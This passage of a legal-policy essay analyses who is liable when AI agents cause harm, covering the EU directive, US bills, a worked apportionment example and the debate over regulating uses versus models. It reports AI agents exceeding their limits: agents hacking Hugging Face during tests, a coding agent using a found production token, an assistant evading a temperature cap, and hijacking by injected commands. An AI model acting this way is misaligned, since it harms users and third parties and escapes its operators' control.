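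Companies that publish model weights may not always qualify for this exemption. Supplying software for a price is commercial, and so is supplying it in exchange for personal data, unless the supplier uses the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. Some companies may give a model away in the hope of selling computing power to the people who run it. An injured person could fairly argue that this is commercial too, because the directive covers free products that a company supplies for business reasons, such as samples in a sponsorship campaign. A model may also fall outside the exemption because of its licence. Open-source licences let anyone run, change and redistribute the software, which a licence that shuts out large competitors or forbids certain uses arguably does not.

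### Proving the defect

Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public can reasonably expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including foreseeable use and any ability of the product to learn after the sale. Foreseeable use includes a user's lapse of concentration, which would cover the caretaker who approves sixty requests a day without reading them. A warning cannot by itself make an unsafe product safe. The directive's recitals, introductory paragraphs that guide courts but do not bind them, add that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm that behaviour causes. This is much of what Abungu wants from American judges.

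The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. If the sister shows that her claim is plausible, the court must order the companies to disclose the relevant evidence they hold, within limits that protect trade secrets. The court can also require them to present technical material in a form she and the judge can follow. If a company fails to disclose what it should, the court presumes that its product was defective unless the company proves otherwise.

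Courts must also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary use. The recitals give the example of a glass bottle that explodes. An AI assistant that responds to a complaint about a lukewarm shower by sending out scalding water seems to malfunction just as obviously. Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the damage if such defects typically cause damage of that kind, as overheated water causes burns.

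In Abungu's hospital example, an agent ranked a heart patient's operation too low and the patient died. The family can't point to an obvious malfunction like an exploding bottle. But if the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult even after disclosure, they need only show that a defect was likely, perhaps by pointing to other patients the agent ranked badly. They don't have to explain how the model works. The same rule can help if they also can't prove that the ranking caused the death. The company can rebut any of these presumptions with its own evidence.

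These rules would change less in the United States than in much of Europe. American plaintiffs can already demand documents from the other side before trial, while many European courts give claimants much less access to a company's files and require a higher degree of probability. The bigger attraction for Americans would be not having to prove carelessness.

### Updates, unknown defects and other people's mistakes

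A manufacturer can ordinarily escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after it sold the product. It cannot use this defence if the defect came from software, updates or a substantial modification within its control, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. Having the ability to supply updates counts as control. The rule therefore bears most heavily on a developer that runs the model on its own servers. It is lenient towards one that published the weights, even if that developer is outside the open-source exemption. (An owner who ignores a safety update loses some or all of the protection.)

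The developer's best defence is that the defect came from the design of the finished product or from the integrator's instructions. This defence resembles the American component-parts rule. The developer has a good case if the model followed standing instructions to settle complaints quickly without waking the staff, but not if it ignored a clear instruction to stay below 50°C.

The most disputed defence will probably be that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The test is the most advanced knowledge available anywhere, and a manufacturer must keep up with that knowledge for as long as it controls the product. An integrator could not claim that prompt injection was unknown, but it might argue that nobody could have predicted its assistant would get around a temperature cap by closing a valve. As in American arguments about foreseeability,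 much depends on how broadly the problem is described, and the recital on unexpected behaviour favours a broad description. Member states may abolish the defence for particular kinds of product if they can justify it in the public interest, so outcomes could vary by country.

A third party's act does not reduce what a manufacturer owes. If a hijacker plants a command that makes the assistant overheat the boiler, and the assistant was defective because it followed the command, the integrator pays in full. The same is true if a landlord's carelessness contributed to the harm, and the integrator would have to pursue the landlord separately under national law. Under the European rule, Tesla would have owed the whole $129 million in compensation in *Benavides* once a court found its car defective, and it would have had to seek McGee's share from McGee. It probably would not have faced punitive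 damages, though, since most European courts don't award them.

Under the directive, only the injured person's own fault can reduce the award, so a contractual cap like Cursor's would not limit what an injured consumer could claim.

### Losses outside the directive

Only human beings can claim under the directive, and only for death or personal injury (including a medically recognised psychological condition), damage to property other than the product itself, or the destruction or corruption of data. The directive excludes property used solely for professional purposes and data used even partly for them. Purely financial loss, invasions of privacy and discrimination are not enough for a claim on their own.

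Suppose an agent wipes a wedding photographer's laptop, and a specialist charges €1,500 to recover the family's holiday pictures and €4,000 to recover the clients' wedding pictures. The photographer can claim only the €1,500. If a free backup had held all the files, the photographer could claim nothing.

PocketOS and Hugging Face would recover nothing under the directive because they are companies, and neither would the person who lost a place in the fitness class, because the directive does not list that kind of loss. It is therefore a good remedy for the boiler accident but almost useless for the agent incidents of 2026.

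In 2022 the European Commission tried to fill part of this gap by proposing a separate AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems, and could in some cases have presumed that a company's fault had caused what its AI system did. These powers would have helped the sister in her claim against the landlord. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 after concluding that legislators were unlikely to agree on it, so claims against deployers still depend on national law.

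### California's bar on the autonomy defence

Of the American jurisdictions considered here, only California has already changed its law on this point. The governor approved the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) on 13 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* now bars any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" artificial intelligence from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The rule therefore covers developers, integrators and deployers. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's bill analysis, *AB 316*, lists the state's federation of labor unions among the supporters and the Chamber of Commerce and the trade group TechNet among the opponents.

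The bar still lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of other people or companies. In the valve case, the integrator can't argue that it owes nothing because the assistant closed the valve by itself, but it can argue that a careful company would not have foreseen this and that the landlord should have fitted a thermostat. The barred and permitted arguments use nearly the same facts, so judges will have to keep defendants from presenting the barred argument as one about foreseeability or comparative fault.

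The law probably still prevents a company from presenting its agent's decision as a superseding cause, as though a stranger had intervened. It should also prevent a jury from assigning 40% of the fault to the agent, which would leave the sister unpaid for that share because the agent has no money. But the law creates no new claim, so she must still prove negligence or a defective product, and California does not presume either for her.

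### The AI LEAD Act

Federal proposals would go further, but the Trump administration prefers to rely on existing law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has told Congress that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate." However, Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that few precedents establish who pays for the harm a rogue agent causes or how careful its developer must be.

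| Proposal | Who could be liable | On what basis | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Developers, and deployers in some cases | A defective AI product | A Senate bill since September 2025, not law |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Developers and operators of agents | Hacking by an agent, with a test of knowledge or care | Announced around 1 October 2026, not law |
| CLAIM Act | Developers | Harm by an agent, despite reasonable care | Discussion draft |

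Bills that have not passed will lapse when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act (U.S. Senate, *S. 2937*, 2025), which went to the Judiciary Committee on 29 September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products under federal law, ending the state-by-state argument over whether software counts as a product. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025), a law firm's summary, lists claims against developers for defective design, failure to warn, breach of express warranty and strict liability. Individuals and state attorneys general could sue.

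According to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, one way to prove a defective design is to show that a reasonable alternative existed. That is easy for the boiler assistant, because the integrator could have capped the temperature, but harder for the model. In Anthropic's simulations, its newer models took severely harmful actions less often than Mythos 5, but a safer model released later does not prove that anyone could have built it earlier. The EU directive addresses the same problem by providing that a better product does not, by itself, make an older one defective.

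Deployers would be liable for modifying a system without authorisation or for misusing it. Otherwise they could ask the court to dismiss the claim if the developer was available and able to pay. Like the EU directive, this mostly sends claims up the supply chain. The bill's main liability provisions refer to developers and deployers, with no separate category for integrators, so an integrator's liability would depend heavily on which of the two it counted as. If it counted as a deployer, the company that connected the model to the boiler might be dismissed from the case while the developer stayed in it. That would be strange, because the integrator chose the tools and wrote the instructions.

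The *AI LEAD Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, is more generous than the directive in one respect. The headings of its main liability sections refer to harm to a "business or consumer", so companies such as PocketOS might be able to use it. Another part, on unconscionable limits on liability, could affect caps like the one in Cursor's terms.

### The Hawley-Murphy bill on hacking agents

Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator, aimed their AI Agent Accountability Act at break-ins like the one at Hugging Face. It would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which now requires intent. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Leonard Bailey, a former head of a Justice Department cybersecurity unit, would not bring a charge over these incidents under the current statute. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer, partly disagrees, and thinks that after several such incidents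 a company can hardly deny knowing what its agents may do.

The bill would set separate tests for operators and developers, according to *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026). An operator would face criminal and civil liability if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking. A developer would face both if it failed to take reasonable precautions when it knew or should have known that the agent could hack. The US Attorney General and state attorneys general could bring cases.

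The developer's test is close to ordinary negligence. Any strong coding model can hack to some degree, so most developers would meet the knowledge condition, and the outcome of a trial would depend on their precautions. OpenAI would have to defend its sandbox and its response to the warnings in May and July. Anthropic would have to explain why nobody checked whether its tests could reach the internet. The man who wanted a fitness class would probably not be liable as an operator, at least for the first booking, because he did not know what his agent would do.

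Under the bill, victims could recover money for investigation and repairs, but the senators would have to reconcile it with the statute's existing bar on civil suits over negligently designed software. Punishing carelessness as a crime is also open to fair objection. Murphy has suggested that executives could go to prison, a punishment criminal law usually reserves for people who knew they were doing wrong or consciously took a serious risk. The civil half of the bill is easier to defend. Bailey doubts the bill for a different reason, which is that hacking laws are supposed to apply in the same way to every technology.

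It is unclear whether the bill has been introduced. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported on 1 October that the senators had introduced it, but Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) called it upcoming on the same day. Roll Call also noted that Hawley was at odds with much of his party.

### The CLAIM Act draft

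Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act on 7 October 2026. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. According to *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026), it would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care.

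Trahan's approach would be the largest change of the three. A developer with good precautions wins under the Hawley-Murphy bill, and the AI LEAD Act generally requires the plaintiff to show something wrong with the product or its warnings. Trahan's approach would let Hugging Face skip the argument over whether OpenAI's sandbox was good enough. It would address Gabriel Weil's complaint that an agent can do something that would be a crime if a person did it, and nobody is liable. It would also be closer than current law to what Bessent told Congress, although he was arguing against new legislation.

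It is hard to decide which harms the developer should be liable for. If the landlord had ordered the assistant to scald a tenant, few people would want a careful developer to pay. Limiting the developer's liability to things the agent did without being asked would avoid that result, but the parties would again argue about what the instructions meant. The draft would also need to specify whether an integrator counts as a developer, and whether a developer that pays can recover part of the damages from a careless deployer.

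## A worked example: dividing a $3 million injury among three companies

In a new version of the boiler case, also invented, the victim is a tenant who complains that her shower is lukewarm. The landlord's AI agent tries to set the water to 100 degrees Fahrenheit, a comfortable temperature for a shower, but sends the number 100 to a control panel that reads Celsius. The boiler heats the water as far as it can, and the shower burns the tenant badly. She did nothing careless. Her medical care and lost earnings come to $3 million.

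The developer had not tested its model enough to find that it sometimes mixes up units. The integrator offered a confirmation step, in which a person approves any large change to the boiler, but left it off by default. The landlord knew about the step but did not want to pay someone to approve changes.

### Whether skipping the step was careless

The step would have cost the landlord $4,000 a year in staff time. Suppose that without it the chance of an injury like this was 1 in 500 each year, and that a person checking the change would have caught the mistake. The expected loss is

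$3,000,000 × 1/500 = $6,000 a year

which is more than $4,000, so under Learned Hand's formula the landlord was careless to go without the step.

Hand (1947) devised the formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, which also concerned something its owner had left unattended. In January 1944 a barge loaded with flour was moored at a crowded pier in New York. Two men from a tug adjusted its lines badly, and it drifted into a tanker whose propeller broke a hole in it. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat, but its attendant had gone ashore the day before, so nobody noticed the leak and it sank. Hand held that the owner should have had someone aboard during the working hours of daylight. He declined to require an attendant at all times, because the danger varies with the place and the weather, and "the barge must not be the bargee's prison".

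The landlord's lawyers would attack the numbers, since the margin is only $2,000. At a risk of 1 in 750, the two sides of the formula are equal, and at 1 in 1,000, skipping the step would have been reasonable. They might also argue that the caretaker would have approved the change without reading it. The formula counts only the loss that a precaution would prevent, so if the caretaker would have missed half of such mistakes, the step was worth $3,000 a year instead of $6,000. The tenant's lawyers would answer that the calculation should also include the smaller burns that the step prevents.

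If the integrator had built in a cheaper precaution, a temperature cap that cut the annual risk to 1 in 10,000, the remaining expected loss would be $300 a year, and a landlord could sensibly do without the confirmation step.

The integrator is also better placed than the landlord to know the risk. A landlord with one building could run the assistant for decades without an accident, but an integrator with 500 such customers should expect about one scalding a year. After the first, the integrator would have trouble claiming that it didn't know about the risk.

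### What each company owes

The Hand formula can show that a company was careless, but not how to divide the damages. In the barge case, the judges split the loss from the sinking equally among the barge's owner and the two companies responsible for the tug. Modern juries assign percentages instead. Michigan's *MCL 600.6304* requires them to consider the nature of each person's conduct and how far it caused the damage, which leaves them a lot of discretion.

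Suppose the jury puts 50% of the fault on the landlord, 30% on the integrator and 20% on the developer. If all three can pay, they owe $1.5 million, $900,000 and $600,000. If the integrator is insolvent and uninsured, states disagree about whether someone else must pay its $900,000 or the tenant goes without it.

Under **several liability**, each defendant owes only its own share, so the tenant collects $2.1 million. Florida uses this rule. The Florida Senate's *2025 Florida Statutes* (2025) direct courts to enter judgment by percentage of fault, and HPY Law's *How Settlement Credits Work* explains that the rule covers product liability and ordinary negligence claims but not intentional torts.

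Under **joint and several liability**, which Maryland uses, the tenant can collect the whole $3 million from either solvent company, even the developer with its 20% share. The company that pays can then seek contribution from the others for their shares. If contribution is limited to each company's own share, a developer that pays everything recovers $1.5 million from the landlord and bears the other $1.5 million. A landlord that pays everything recovers $600,000 from the developer and bears $2.4 million. The tenant's choice of whom to pursue therefore decides which company covers the integrator's share.

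Alabama generally allows no contribution between wrongdoers, according to *Joint and Several Liability and Contribution Laws in All 50 States* (2018), a chart by the law firm Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer, updated in June 2026. A developer that had paid all the damages there would usually be unable to recover anything from the other two companies. Massachusetts divides the loss equally, whatever the percentages of fault.

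**Reallocation** starts with separate shares and then spreads the uncollectible one over the remaining defendants in proportion to their fault. The landlord and the developer stand at 50 to 20, so the landlord takes five-sevenths of the $900,000 and the developer two-sevenths:

Landlord: $1,500,000 + $642,857 = $2,142,857

Developer: $600,000 + $257,143 = $857,143

Connecticut's statute, which FindLaw reproduces, works this way for economic damages such as medical bills and lost earnings. The tenant must first try in good faith to collect from the integrator, then ask the court, within a year of the final judgment, to reallocate the unpaid share. For pain and suffering, each solvent defendant pays only its own percentage of the shortfall. If $1.2 million of the $3 million had been for pain, the integrator's unpaid share of that would be $360,000. The landlord would cover half of it and the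 developer a fifth, leaving the tenant $108,000 short.

The table assumes, as in the main example, that all the damages are economic.

| State and rule | Landlord pays | Developer pays | Tenant collects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida, several | $1,500,000 | $600,000 | $2,100,000 |
| Maryland, joint and several | Up to $3,000,000 | Up to $3,000,000 | $3,000,000 |
| Connecticut, reallocation | $2,142,857 | $857,143 | $3,000,000 |
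| Oregon, reallocation that spares small shares | $2,400,000 | $600,000 | $3,000,000 |
| Minnesota, product liability claim | $1,500,000 | $1,500,000 | $3,000,000 |

The Oregon Revised Statutes' *Liability of defendants several only* never increase the share of a party with 25% of the fault or less, so the landlord must cover the integrator's whole unpaid share. In a product claim, the Minnesota Legislature's *Apportionment of Damages* divides a company's unpaid share only among the others in the chain of manufacture and distribution. The landlord is outside that chain, so the developer alone would cover the integrator's share, provided that a court treats the assistant as a product. In other claims the Minnesota tenant would probably collect only $2.1 million, because a defendant who is only severally liable owes no more than the jury originally gave it, according to a ruling described in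 Foley Mansfield's *Minnesota Supreme Court Confirms Reallocation of Damages*. The New Hampshire General Court's *Apportionment of Damages* also combines several liability for smaller shares with reallocation, so a developer there could also argue that it owes only its original share.

Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer count seven states with pure joint and several liability, 14 with pure several liability and 29 with some mixture of the two. The labels are rough. For example, Connecticut appears among the pure several states although it reallocates uncollectible shares. The American Law Institute's *Apportionment of Liability* (2000) sets out five alternative schemes without recommending one.

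Many of the mixed states use a threshold. Under the Iowa Code's *Joint and several liability* (2026), a defendant with at least half of the fault is jointly and severally liable for economic damages. The landlord, at exactly 50%, could have to pay all $3 million. At 49% it would owe $1.47 million. Minnesota sets the line at more than 50%, so the same landlord would owe only its own share there. California has no threshold. It makes every careless defendant jointly liable for economic damages, however small its share, but only severally liable for pain and suffering. White and Williams' *Joint and Several Liability* adds that in California product cases, companies in one chain of distribution may be jointly liable for everything, though the courts disagree about this.

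ATRA's *Joint and Several Liability*, from a group that campaigns for limits on lawsuits, calls the joint rule unfair and irrational because a defendant with 5% of the fault may have to pay for bankrupt companies with 95%. But those percentages measure blame, not how much of the injury each company caused. The tenant would not have been burned if the developer had found the flaw in its model. Somebody has to bear the integrator's $900,000 share, and the tenant was not at fault. The developer, unlike the tenant, could also have asked whether its customer was insured. ATRA's side has a better argument about the rule's consequences. Developers would tend to be the richest companies in the chain, and if they had to pay whatever integrators could not, they might refuse to supply small ones.

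The choice of rule can affect whether the landlord pays for the confirmation step. Under several liability, the landlord bears half of an expected loss of $6,000, or $3,000 a year. The step costs $4,000, so a landlord who cares only about money will skip it, even though it costs less than the total loss it would prevent. If the integrator is likely to be insolvent, the landlord's expected cost rises to about $4,286 a year under Connecticut's rule and $4,800 under Oregon's, which makes the step cheaper than going without it. A solvent integrator could get the same result under several liability by taking $1,500 a year off the price for customers who switch the step on. This would reduce the landlord's cost for the step to $2,500 and save the integrator $1,800 in expected damages.

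Most tort claims settle before judgment, as van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) note in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, and the settlement rules can also cost the tenant money. Suppose she accepts $400,000 from the developer. Connecticut then subtracts the developer's full 20% share, or $600,000, from her award, and she cannot recover the $200,000 difference. California generally subtracts only the $400,000, and she can still pursue the landlord for the other $2.6 million.

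### Changing one fact at a time

Suppose that strangers have been using the showers in the basement, the landlord tells the agent to scald trespassers, and the agent mistakes the tenant for one. The landlord has set a trap, as in *Katko*, and most or all of the responsibility moves to the landlord. The integrator and the developer would argue that the landlord's deliberate wrong relieves them of liability, and the tenant would reply that a careful company's agent should refuse such an order. In Minnesota, someone who commits an intentional tort owes the whole award, whatever their share of the fault. Connecticut does not let juries divide fault between careless and intentional wrongdoers. If the integrator and developer were careless too, the statute's wording suggests that those two would divide the full $3 million. The developer's 20% would become 40%, or $1.2 million, before accounting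 for the integrator's insolvency.

If the integrator had removed the confirmation step from the product, the landlord could not have switched it on, and much of the landlord's share would move to the integrator. Some of the developer's share would also move there if its model had come with the step already on. A jury might settle on 60% for the integrator, 30% for the landlord and 10% for the developer. That verdict seems fair, but a tenant in Florida would collect $1.2 million instead of $2.1 million, because the extra blame has gone to the integrator, which has no money.

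The developer's share grows if it knew that the model mixed up units and did not warn customers. Even if the risk in each building were only 1 in 100,000 a year, the expected loss would be $30 per building, far more than the cost of an email. The other two shares shrink, because a warned landlord or integrator might have capped the temperature. The developer could also face punitive damages, which would not reduce what the others owe. In Oregon, once its own share passed 25%, it would lose its protection from having to cover the integrator's unpaid share. If the developer had sent a clear warning and the integrator had ignored it, the shares would move the other way.

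If a criminal hijacks the agent, there is a fourth wrongdoer, whom probably nobody can find. The companies would first argue that the hijacking is a superseding cause, but van der Merwe and his co-authors expect the AI industry's own warnings about misuse to count against that argument. Suppose the argument fails, and the jury is allowed to assign the hijacker a share of the fault. It chooses 60%, leaving 20% for the landlord, 12% for the integrator and 8% for the developer. Under pure several liability, the tenant collects $840,000. In Connecticut, the jury can't divide fault between an intentional wrongdoer and careless ones, so the full $3 million would still be divided among the companies.

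In Florida, the landlord could probably use the state's 2023 rule on counting a criminal's fault, because it owns the building. The developer probably could not, and would have to find another way around *Merrill Crossings*, the Wal-Mart shooting case.

In an EU country, if the new directive covered the assistant, the makers would bear more of the liability and the landlord less. If a defect in the model caused the accident, the developer would owe the tenant all $3 million, even though the integrator is insolvent. But if the model was sound and the integrator had given it the wrong units, the tenant would have only a claim against the insolvent integrator and a claim against the landlord under national law.

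### What insurance changes

The figures so far assume that the integrator has no insurance. If it had a $1 million liability policy that covered the accident, its insurer would owe the $900,000, since an American liability policy normally stays in force when the policyholder goes bankrupt. The tenant would collect $3 million in every state, so the choice between several and joint liability would hardly matter to her.

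Insurers have begun to exclude AI from ordinary policies. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, issued optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026, and the broadest of them removes cover for bodily injury. Generative AI means systems that produce text, code or other content, and an insurer would say that the definition includes an agent whose model wrote the command to the boiler. The landlord's lawyer might answer that the injury arose from hot water and a badly labelled control panel. Courts often read unclear exclusions in the policyholder's favour, but this one was written specifically for generative AI.

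If the exclusion also applies to the landlord's policy, the landlord will owe $1.5 million without insurance and may go bankrupt too. The tenant would then collect only the developer's $600,000 in Florida, and also in Oregon, where the developer's 20% share is too small for the others' unpaid shares to be reallocated to it. In Maryland the developer would owe all $3 million and have nobody to recover the others' shares from.

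Besides the novelty of AI, insurers have reason to be cautious because many injuries could happen at once. They can cover house fires because most houses do not burn on the same day. With 10,000 buildings and a 1 in 500 risk of a scalding in each building every year, an insurer would expect about 20 scaldings a year, or $60 million in claims, and could charge each landlord a little over $6,000 a year. But all the buildings may use the same model. If an update introduced the mistake everywhere on the same night, claims could reach $30 billion. An insurer can limit what it pays on each policy and in total, but a total limit would leave some tenants uncompensated if that happened.

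When cover is available, its price can encourage some of the precautions that the Hand formula calls for. If an insurer charges $6,000 for a building without the confirmation step and $500 for one with it, the landlord has a good reason to spend the $4,000 on that step. Van der Merwe and his co-authors think that insurers could act as private regulators in this way, and that an annual premium may influence a company more reliably than a lawsuit that might never come. They also acknowledge doubts about whether insurers monitor their customers that closely. In 2024 they could not tell from the public record whether the leading developers had such insurance.

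Liability policies also normally exclude injuries that the policyholder meant to cause, so the landlord who ordered the agent to scald trespassers would probably not be covered even if the policy had no AI exclusion.

### What indemnities change

If the landlord had promised to indemnify the integrator, much as Cursor's customers do for Anysphere, the landlord could have to pay $2.4 million, its own share plus the integrator's. But the tenant might not get the extra $900,000. Because the landlord made the promise to the integrator, the money could go into the integrator's bankruptcy, where the tenant would have to share it with other creditors.

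An indemnity from the insolvent integrator to the developer would be worthless. A developer that wants protection has to ask for proof of insurance when it signs the contract and check that the policy does not exclude AI.

Large AI companies also indemnify their business customers, but these indemnities typically cover copyright claims over a model's output, not burns, so the landlord could not assume that one would help.

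Legislators could require insurance. Van der Merwe and his co-authors point to the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which required it for civilian nuclear power in the United States. If every integrator whose agents control physical equipment had to carry $3 million of insurance, the tenant would be paid in full under any of the rules for dividing liability, even Florida's. The requirement would also keep out integrators that no insurer will accept. That is partly its purpose, but it would also exclude some careful newcomers with no track record.

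## The proposal to regulate uses of AI instead of models

A law requiring integrators to carry insurance would bind them before anyone got hurt. Lawyers call such rules ex ante, and they call lawsuits brought after the harm, like those in the earlier cases, ex post. Legislators who want ex ante rules have to decide separately whether to regulate AI models, the companies that build the models or the ways people use them.

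| Aimed at | In advance | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Models | A developer needs a licence to publish a model | A victim claims that the model was defective |
| Companies | A developer must publish its safety plans and hire auditors | A victim claims that the developer tested carelessly |
| Uses | A hospital must test an agent before it sets drug doses | A tenant sues the landlord who connected the boiler |

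Several prominent people in the AI industry want legislators to concentrate on the bottom row and leave models alone.

### Five tiers of use

The technologist John deVadoss proposed such a plan in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* in 2026. He sorts uses of AI into five tiers, with stricter duties for more dangerous uses. The first two cover general chat and routine help such as drafting, where companies would have to do little more than disclose that AI is involved. The third covers tools that influence decisions about individuals, such as screening job applicants, and would require a risk assessment and human oversight. The fourth covers safety-critical work in hospitals and infrastructure, and would add testing before use and monitoring afterwards. The fifth covers uses that are dangerous in themselves, such as faking someone's voice to get past a security check. He would restrict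 these to licensed operators or ban them.

Regulators would enforce the tiers at points that most AI businesses have to pass through, such as app stores, cloud platforms and payment systems. Congress took this approach in a 2006 statute that requires payment companies to block payments to unlawful gambling websites. The method works less well when nobody pays for anything. For example, the assistant that removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list in Australia ran on a free, open-source platform.

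DeVadoss has two main reasons for not regulating models directly. The first is that nobody can recall published weights. This is a good reason not to waste effort on models that are already public, and it weakens any national rule if developers in other countries publish comparable models. But it supports the opposite conclusion for unpublished models, because the best time to apply a rule against a permanent mistake is before the developer makes it.

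His other reason is that requiring a licence to publish may violate the US First Amendment. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the amendment's protection of speech covers computer source code, and judges are especially hostile to rules that require official permission before publication. The argument is plausible but not conclusive. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court accepted that code is speech but upheld an order that stopped a website from posting a program for unlocking DVDs, because the order was aimed at what the program did. Weights are numbers that nobody wrote for other people to read, so a court might be even more willing to treat them as a working device. No court appears to have decided the question.

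The free-speech objection is also much weaker against a rule that lets developers publish freely and only requires them to report on their testing. The objection can still succeed against such rules. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that required social media companies to report how they handle certain kinds of content.

Another problem with the tiers is that an agent can move between them. The boiler assistant belongs in the second tier while it reads complaints and orders parts, and in the fourth as soon as the landlord enters the boiler password. An agent can also change tiers on its own. PocketOS's coding agent was working on a test copy of the software until it found a token that controlled the live database. So a tier fixed at the time of sale could soon be wrong, and a workable rule would have to bind whoever gives the agent more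 access.

### The hammer and the electric motor

Perault (2025), writing for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argues in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* that the law should target harmful uses of AI instead of how models are built. If someone hurts a person with a hammer, the law punishes the attacker and has no special rules for making hammers, and he thinks AI should be treated the same way. Fraud is illegal whether or not the fraudster uses AI, so he wants governments to enforce existing laws, train prosecutors to build cases involving AI and help agencies share information. He argues that complicated rules on building models would burden start-ups most, because large companies can afford the lawyers.

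Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and AI entrepreneur, compares an AI model to an electric motor. According to Computing and Society's *How should AI be regulated?*, he would regulate the blender, dialysis machine or guided bomb that contains the motor rather than the motor itself. He relies on *AI safety is not a model property*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They point out that a model asked to write a persuasive email has no way to distinguish a marketer from a fraudster. The danger depends on context the model lacks, so making it refuse such requests would block honest users without stopping determined criminals.

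In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, argues that licensing would concentrate power by leaving the strongest models in the hands of a few companies while everyone else got a restricted service. People who wanted full access could still steal the weights or spend about $100 million (his 2023 estimate) on training their own. He also thinks that many experts working openly with powerful models would find and fix more dangers than a few companies could. In a later passage quoted by Willison (2024), he argues that if the makers of general-purpose tools were liable for every misuse, only big businesses with large legal teams could build them.

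All three have something to gain. Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI start-ups, although it describes posts like Perault's as the personal views of staff. Ng runs a fund that creates and backs AI companies, and Howard later co-founded a company that builds products on AI models. Howard notes that many contributors to a leading 2023 paper in favour of regulating frontier models had ties to OpenAI and Google, which could meet requirements that small rivals could not. These interests are a reason to check the arguments carefully, but they don't show that the arguments are wrong.

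The hammer example supports Perault's argument less than it seems to. In *Dunham v. Vaughan & Bushnell* (1969), a chip flew off a claw hammer and blinded a man in one eye. The Illinois Supreme Court upheld a $50,000 award against the hammer's maker and its wholesaler because the hammer was defective. So although the attacker is liable for an attack with a hammer, the maker is liable for injuries caused by a defect in it. Similarly, the component-parts rule would protect a motor maker from claims about somebody else's badly designed dialysis machine, but not from claims about its own motor catching fire. Both examples support protecting developers from claims about misuse of a sound model. They give little support for protecting a developer whose model makes the dangerous mistake itself, as the boiler assistant's did when it confused Fahrenheit with Celsius.

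The English Act of 1827 is a better precedent for punishing use, because it punished people who set spring guns and not the gunsmiths. But when an AI agent chooses its own target, there may be no equivalent of the person who set the gun.

### Faults that users cannot fix

Dean Ball, who later worked in the White House science office, and Ramakrishnan argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that rules on use miss the most worrying dangers of advanced AI. In their view, a tendency to deceive people, for example, would arise while the developer was training the model, and customers would generally be unable to detect it or do much about it. A rule on use makes even less sense if the model blackmails or defrauds its own user, because the rule would then regulate the victim.

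Ordinary faults can be just as hard for a customer to find. Suppose a model mixes up units in one of every 1,000 requests to change a temperature. A landlord who tries it 300 times before trusting it has a 74% chance of seeing nothing wrong, because

0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74

A developer whose customers send a million such requests should expect about 1,000 failures. It may not notice them all, but it is far more likely than the landlord to find the fault, and it can retrain the model for everyone.

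Rules on use could still put pressure on developers indirectly. If a hospital may not deploy an agent that fails a safety test, it will buy from a developer whose model passes. This would probably work quite well for large buyers in a few regulated industries, but much less well for a landlord with one building, who has no testing staff and no influence over the developer.

The test incidents of 2026 are a harder problem for the proposal. Howard wrote in 2023 that "developing a model cannot be a harmful activity", because a model does nothing until someone uses it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while the company was still measuring what they could do, and no customer was involved. It is reasonable to count a test as a use and OpenAI as the user, but a rule on uses would then govern what developers do in their own labs before release, which is much of what its supporters hoped to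 avoid. DeVadoss's enforcement points would not have helped much, because the research model was not in any app store and nobody was paying for it.

A rule that put all the responsibility on users would also leave some victims without compensation, like the tenant in the $3 million example if her landlord was uninsured and went bankrupt. Legislators could address this by requiring insurance for the higher tiers, and deVadoss lists insurers as one of his enforcement points. But the requirement would amount to a ban for deployers who could not find a policy that covers AI.

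DeVadoss's own fifth tier goes beyond uses, because to decide which systems belong in it, regulators would have to find out what a model can do, which is what supporters of rules on models want. He could say that the tier is a narrow exception for tools with no honest purpose, but it would be difficult to keep narrow. A model that finds software flaws for companies to repair will also find them for attackers, and that ability comes from being good at programming.

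### How far rules on use can reach

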